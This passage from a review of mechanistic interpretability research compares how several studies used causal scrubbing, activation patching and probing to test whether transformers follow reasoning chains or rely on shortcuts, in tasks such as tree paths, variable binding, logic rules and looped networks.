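The graph analysis also helps to explain why the last network failed beyond a lookahead of 14. The researchers checked whether each merge joined the longest stretches of path available in that block, and found that many did not. A position that could add either two vertices or four sometimes added two. The network had more blocks than it needed for the graphs it trained on, so training did not push it to use each block fully.

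This matters for the cutting test because a network with more blocks than it needs, such as a four-block network answering three-step questions, can follow the same chain on several schedules. A researcher who assumes the fastest schedule would then predict the wrong lines and might mistake the mismatch for evidence of a shortcut. Tian and colleagues' four-step task avoids this problem because three blocks are just enough to gather the chain.

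The method has two other limits. The researchers discard lines that are neither merges nor copies from vertices reachable from the start or the goal, so an explained input may also involve a heuristic that the graph leaves out. They acknowledge this possibility. The method is also expensive. For L blocks, n tokens, m inputs and F altered features, they put the cost at

L n² m F forward passes

Six blocks and 128 tokens give 98,304 attention weights. With 41 vertices and 128 positions to alter for each weight, one full-sized input needs about 16.6 million passes, and 2,000 inputs need about 33 billion. Tian and colleagues' test needs only 975 passes per input, 900 for attention lines and 75 for residual connections, but the researcher has to interpret each line.

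### A network that changes method on long paths

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, studied what a network with a fixed reach does beyond that reach. Each input describes a binary tree with 16 nodes by listing its edges as pairs, then gives a leaf as the goal and the root as the starting point. The network writes the path from root to goal one node at a time, choosing each node in a single forward pass. It had six blocks with one head each and was trained on 150,000 trees. It wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

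The network works backwards from the goal. Block 0 joins the two halves of each edge, as in the number task, and copies the goal to the last position. Each later block finds the edge that leads to the node just reached and copies in the node above it. The attention step in block b therefore writes the node that is b edges above the goal, so a network of L blocks can climb L − 1 edges, in this case five.

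Brinkmann and colleagues tested this with causal scrubbing. They paired trees in which the same node was b edges above the goal, then replaced block b's attention output on one tree with its output on the other. For paths of up to five edges, the network kept close to 100% of its performance.

The baseline for that percentage was weak, since it was a network that gives every token the same score. Suppose that there are 16 possible nodes and that the intact network makes almost no errors. A network that merely identified the two children of the current node and picked one at random would then score

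1 − ln 2 / ln 16 = 75%

A score of 80% would therefore have been poor evidence. A score close to 100% leaves little room for a different method.

On longer paths, the first four blocks still mostly behaved as predicted, but the last two did not. After scrubbing, the network gave wrong answers with high confidence. It evidently has other ways of handling these paths, two of which Brinkmann and colleagues found.

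One mechanism is path-merging, in which the network climbs the tree from several places at once and the last position then collects the resulting stretches of path. To do this, the network copies other nodes into positions that hold nothing the task still needs, such as a comma or a token it has already copied elsewhere. Brinkmann and colleagues call these register tokens. To test whether the answer depends on them, they replaced the contents of the register positions after the fourth block with those from another tree, but only where the network had to choose between several children. The replacement had no effect on paths of up to four edges and very little at five, but a clear effect on longer ones.

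The other is a shortcut that looks one step ahead. The last two blocks raise the scores of the current node's children, except leaves. If one child is a leaf but not the goal, the path must go through the other, so the network can choose correctly without tracing the path to the goal. Long paths in these trees have fewer branches, so the shortcut is especially useful for them.

The evidence for the shortcut is less direct. A simple classifier could read the current node's children from the vector at the last position after the sixth block, with an F1 score of 98%, but not at all after the fourth. Brinkmann and colleagues worked out the rest from the attention weights and each edge's contribution to the scores. These results show that the network computes this information and how it could use it, but not how many correct answers depend on it.

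Whether this network reasons or takes shortcuts depends on the input. A critical-line graph for a three-edge path would show the network climbing from the goal, but it would be a poor guide to how the network handles a seven-edge path. Tian and colleagues' network may likewise fall back on a partial search and an informed guess when the chain is too long for it to follow.

Brinkmann and colleagues analysed only inputs that listed the edges from the leaves up to the root, although they had trained the network on shuffled lists. Early observations of other orders suggested similar mechanisms with different register tokens. Brinkmann and colleagues also gave each node two tokens, one for the start of an edge and one for the end, whereas the network in the number task has to distinguish these roles without separate tokens.

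### A shortcut that survives training

In the tree network, the shortcut helps where backward chaining is not enough. By contrast, in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) found a shortcut on inputs where following the chain should also have worked.

The inputs are programs with 16 assignments, such as a = 7, b = a and c = b, followed by a query for one variable. The value is one to four steps away from the queried variable, and other assignments form distracting chains. The network had 12 blocks with eight heads each and was trained on 450,000 programs. It eventually answered over 99.9% of the test programs correctly.

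Accuracy rose in two jumps. For the first 800 training steps it stayed around 12%, while the network learned only that the answer was a number. It then rose to 56%, because the network began to pick the number on the first line or, less reliably, the second. This often worked because the generated programs tended to have the end of a long chain near the top. Accuracy reached 99% only much later in training.

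To see how the finished network found its answers, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the end of the chain, recorded the internal vectors and patched them into the original run. When the answer was below the first two lines, the new number took effect at each assignment along the chain in turn. When the answer was on the first line and the chain had at least two steps, the network moved the number to the last position almost immediately. On programs with the answer on the first line, patching the last position in an early block produced the new number more than 80% of the time, until the end of training.

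The network had therefore kept its shortcut and added chain-following for cases where the shortcut would fail. The shortcut for the second line, however, mattered only in the early phase.

Test accuracy could not have revealed this mixture, because both methods gave the right answer. A cutting test on a single program could also mislead. If the answer is on the program's first line, the test might show a direct connection to the last position, and a reader might conclude that the network cannot follow chains. If the same chain started a few lines further down, the graph could look like step-by-step reasoning. This is a good reason to repeat the test with the facts in different positions.

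The account is less complete for long chains. In four-step programs, patching single positions traced the number only as far as the second assignment. After that, the information may have travelled by several routes, so that no single position mattered much, but the experiment does not establish this.

Wu and colleagues also looked for the parts of the vector that store numbers and variable names. They selected 10 directions for numbers and 26 for names, then swapped only those parts between programs. The swap had the expected effect in 92% of cases for numbers and 87% for names. Patching part of a vector can give misleading results, but here patching whole positions supports the same general conclusion.

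### Choosing the rule before following it

*A Implies B* (2024) adds a choice to the task. A typical problem gives the rules "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", and the facts that A is true, B is false and D is true. The model must work out whether C is true, and its proof has to begin with the fact that proves C, here that A is true. It must therefore find the right rule and the right fact before writing its first token.

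The researchers trained small networks on a version with longer chains. The smallest to reach 100% accuracy in every run had three blocks, three heads per block and no feed-forward steps. Its second block writes a signal at the position of the queried variable, and the sign of this signal shows whether the question concerns the plain chain or the one with "and" or "or". The third block then acts accordingly:

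- **Plain chain:** The second block has already put the answer at the query position, and the third block gives that position over 90% of its attention.
- **Chain with "and" or "or":** The third block gives the query position less than 5% of its attention and looks at the rules and facts instead.

To test the signal, the researchers averaged the second block's attention output over 1,000 questions about the plain chain. When they subtracted this average on 500 such questions, the network consistently gave the right first token for the other chain. When they added it on 500 questions about the other chain, over 95% of the third block's attention moved to the query position, but more than 90% of the answers were wrong for the plain chain.

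This asymmetry makes sense because, when the question concerns the chain with "and" or "or", the network does not seem to work out the plain chain's answer at all. Classifiers trained to read that answer from the network's vectors were right at most 33% of the time. Changing the signal could redirect the third block's attention, but it did not supply the answer the block needed.

Another patch replaced the contents of the last position before the third block with those from a problem that was identical except that "and" was swapped for "or", or the reverse. Accuracy fell from 100% to 71%. The operator makes no difference to the first token when both relevant facts have the same truth value, which is the case in half the problems if truth values are independent and equally likely. Complete reliance on the patched information would therefore lower accuracy by about 50 points. It fell by only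 29, which suggests that the third block also gets the operator from other positions.

The researchers did not confirm exactly how the third block works. They suggest that it matches the variables at the start of the chain with the partial answer from the first two blocks, but leave the full test to later work.

### Necessary and sufficient heads in larger models

*A Implies B* also tests three pretrained language models on a shorter version of the problem. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, the researchers used pairs of questions that differed only in the queried variable, and patched the output of one attention head at a time from one question to the other. The heads that pushed the model towards the other question's answer fell into four groups, which respectively find the relevant rule, move its information to the last position, look up the facts, and select the answer.

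This was their test of necessity. For sufficiency, they let 13 selected heads run normally and fixed all other heads at their values for the other question. They then divided the resulting logit difference by the one in the intact model. A score of 1 means that the selected heads fully preserve the preference for the right answer, and −1 means an equally strong preference for the other question's answer. They repeated the test without each group, and did the same with Mistral-7B:

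| Heads left running normally | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| All four groups | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Without the rule-finding heads | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| Without the rule-moving heads | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| Without the fact-processing heads | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| Without the decision heads | −1.11 | −0.89 |
| None | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Each group is clearly important, and the 13 heads are enough to turn a change of question into a change of answer. This doesn't mean that they can solve the problem alone. The two inputs had the same rules and facts, so any earlier processing of these was still available when the researchers fixed the other heads. The researchers stress this limit and describe sufficiency tests for reasoning as a major open problem. Erasing the early processing might break the model.

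The small network works differently from the larger ones. It mixes the steps together and computes a partial answer before the third block, while the larger models use more distinct groups of heads and do most of their computation after the question appears. Among the larger models, Gemma-2-27B seems to do more in parallel than the 9-billion-parameter model, and it has additional heads that attend to the words "and" and "or".

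### Replacing a half-finished chain

A network that works through a chain of steps should be able to continue from an intermediate result supplied from elsewhere. Two recent studies tested this in looped transformers, which run the same blocks several times in one forward pass.

In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) gave their networks the shuffled edges of a 16-node cycle, a start node and a number of steps. One network ran four blocks eight times and another had 32 separate blocks, so both did the same number of block computations. With the same training settings, the looped network learned the task in all five runs and the 32-block network in none. At a lower learning rate, the 32-block network learned it in four of five.

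The looped and 32-block networks seem to solve the task differently. In most looped networks, a classifier could read successive nodes of the chain from the last position as the loop progressed. In the 32-block network, almost all the nodes became readable only in the last few blocks.

To test whether the answer depended on these vectors, Sesodia and colleagues ran the looped network on a second question about the same cycle with a different start node. Partway through, they copied the vectors at the last position and at the answer's first digit into its run on the original question. In two of three runs, the network gave the second question's answer every time once the patch came after the second loop, and in the third, once it came after the sixth. An untrained network gave neither answer.

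This shows that the patched vectors determine the answer, but not that they hold only the current node. They might also contain the rest of the route or the finished answer. A harder test used a second question with the same start node but a different cycle. If the patch transfers only the current node, the network should follow the second cycle up to the patch and the original cycle after it. The expected answer rose above chance in only one of the five trained networks, where it reached 19%, compared with 6% for random guessing.

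Another network in the study answered 99% of eight-step questions correctly even though the classifier could not recover nodes 2 to 7. The network may have worked with longer stretches of the chain or stored the nodes in a form that a linear classifier cannot recover. Failing to find intermediate steps at one position is therefore weak evidence of memorisation.

Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, ran a similar test with facts stored in the network's weights. Each question gives a starting entity and a chain of ten relations, and the network has to find the entity at the end of that chain. Critical lines alone may not distinguish a memorised answer from one worked out step by step from stored facts, but patching can help.

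Massoli and colleagues replaced only the part of one position's vector that seemed to encode the current entity, using the same part from a question with a different start but the same remaining relations. At loops 2 to 5 of the six, this changed the final answer to the one implied by the new entity in 79% to 97% of cases. Patches of the same size in random directions had this effect 68 to 82 percentage points less often.

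They also used questions that reached the same entity by a different relation. The remaining steps were identical, so the answer should not have changed, and in over 99.5% of cases it didn't. Both results would be hard to explain if the network had stored an answer to the whole question. It seems to continue from the current entity, largely regardless of how it got there. However, the patching results come from one trained network, and from questions on which the classifier had confidently identified the entities up to that point.

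### What the designs establish

The studies differ in how small a part they tested, how much of the route to the answer they traced and what they used for comparison:

| Study | Part tested | Route traced | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* | Single attention weights | Start to goal, for each input | Untrained network |
| Brinkmann and colleagues | One head, or the register positions | Paths of up to five edges, less fully beyond that | Short and long paths |
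| Wu and colleagues | One position or one head | Most chains, but not all of the four-step ones | Answers on different lines, early and late training |
| *A Implies B*, large models | Single heads and whole groups | From the question to the first answer token | The circuit without each group |
| Sesodia and colleagues | Two positions | From the patch to the answer | Untrained network, different cycle |
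| Massoli and colleagues | Part of one position's vector | From the patch to the answer | Random directions, same entity |

The graph-search study comes closest to a critical-line graph and gives the most detailed account of individual answers. But the researchers marked lines one at a time and did not check whether the marked lines alone could produce the answer. The test on Gemma-2-9B checked this for whole heads, but it could not show how those heads had obtained the rules and facts. Brinkmann and colleagues took their replacements from trees that matched on only one node, so their result supports a specific claim about what each head's output means.

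These studies all intervened on the network. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues, 2026) instead worked out a network's procedure mainly from its attention patterns on questions it answered correctly. The network had 12 blocks of one head each, and its letter-pair task was much like the number task. The description is plausible, and the paper supports it with a proof that a single attention layer can carry out the main operation. But because the study made no cuts or patches, it is less certain that the answers depend on the transfers it describes.

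None of the studies compared a chain-following network with a memorising one of equal accuracy. Wu and colleagues came closest by applying the same patches throughout training. At 56% accuracy, their network relied mostly on the first two lines, and patches along the chain had little effect. As the network learned to follow chains and its accuracy rose towards 99%, those patches began to change the answer, a shift that an untrained control cannot show.
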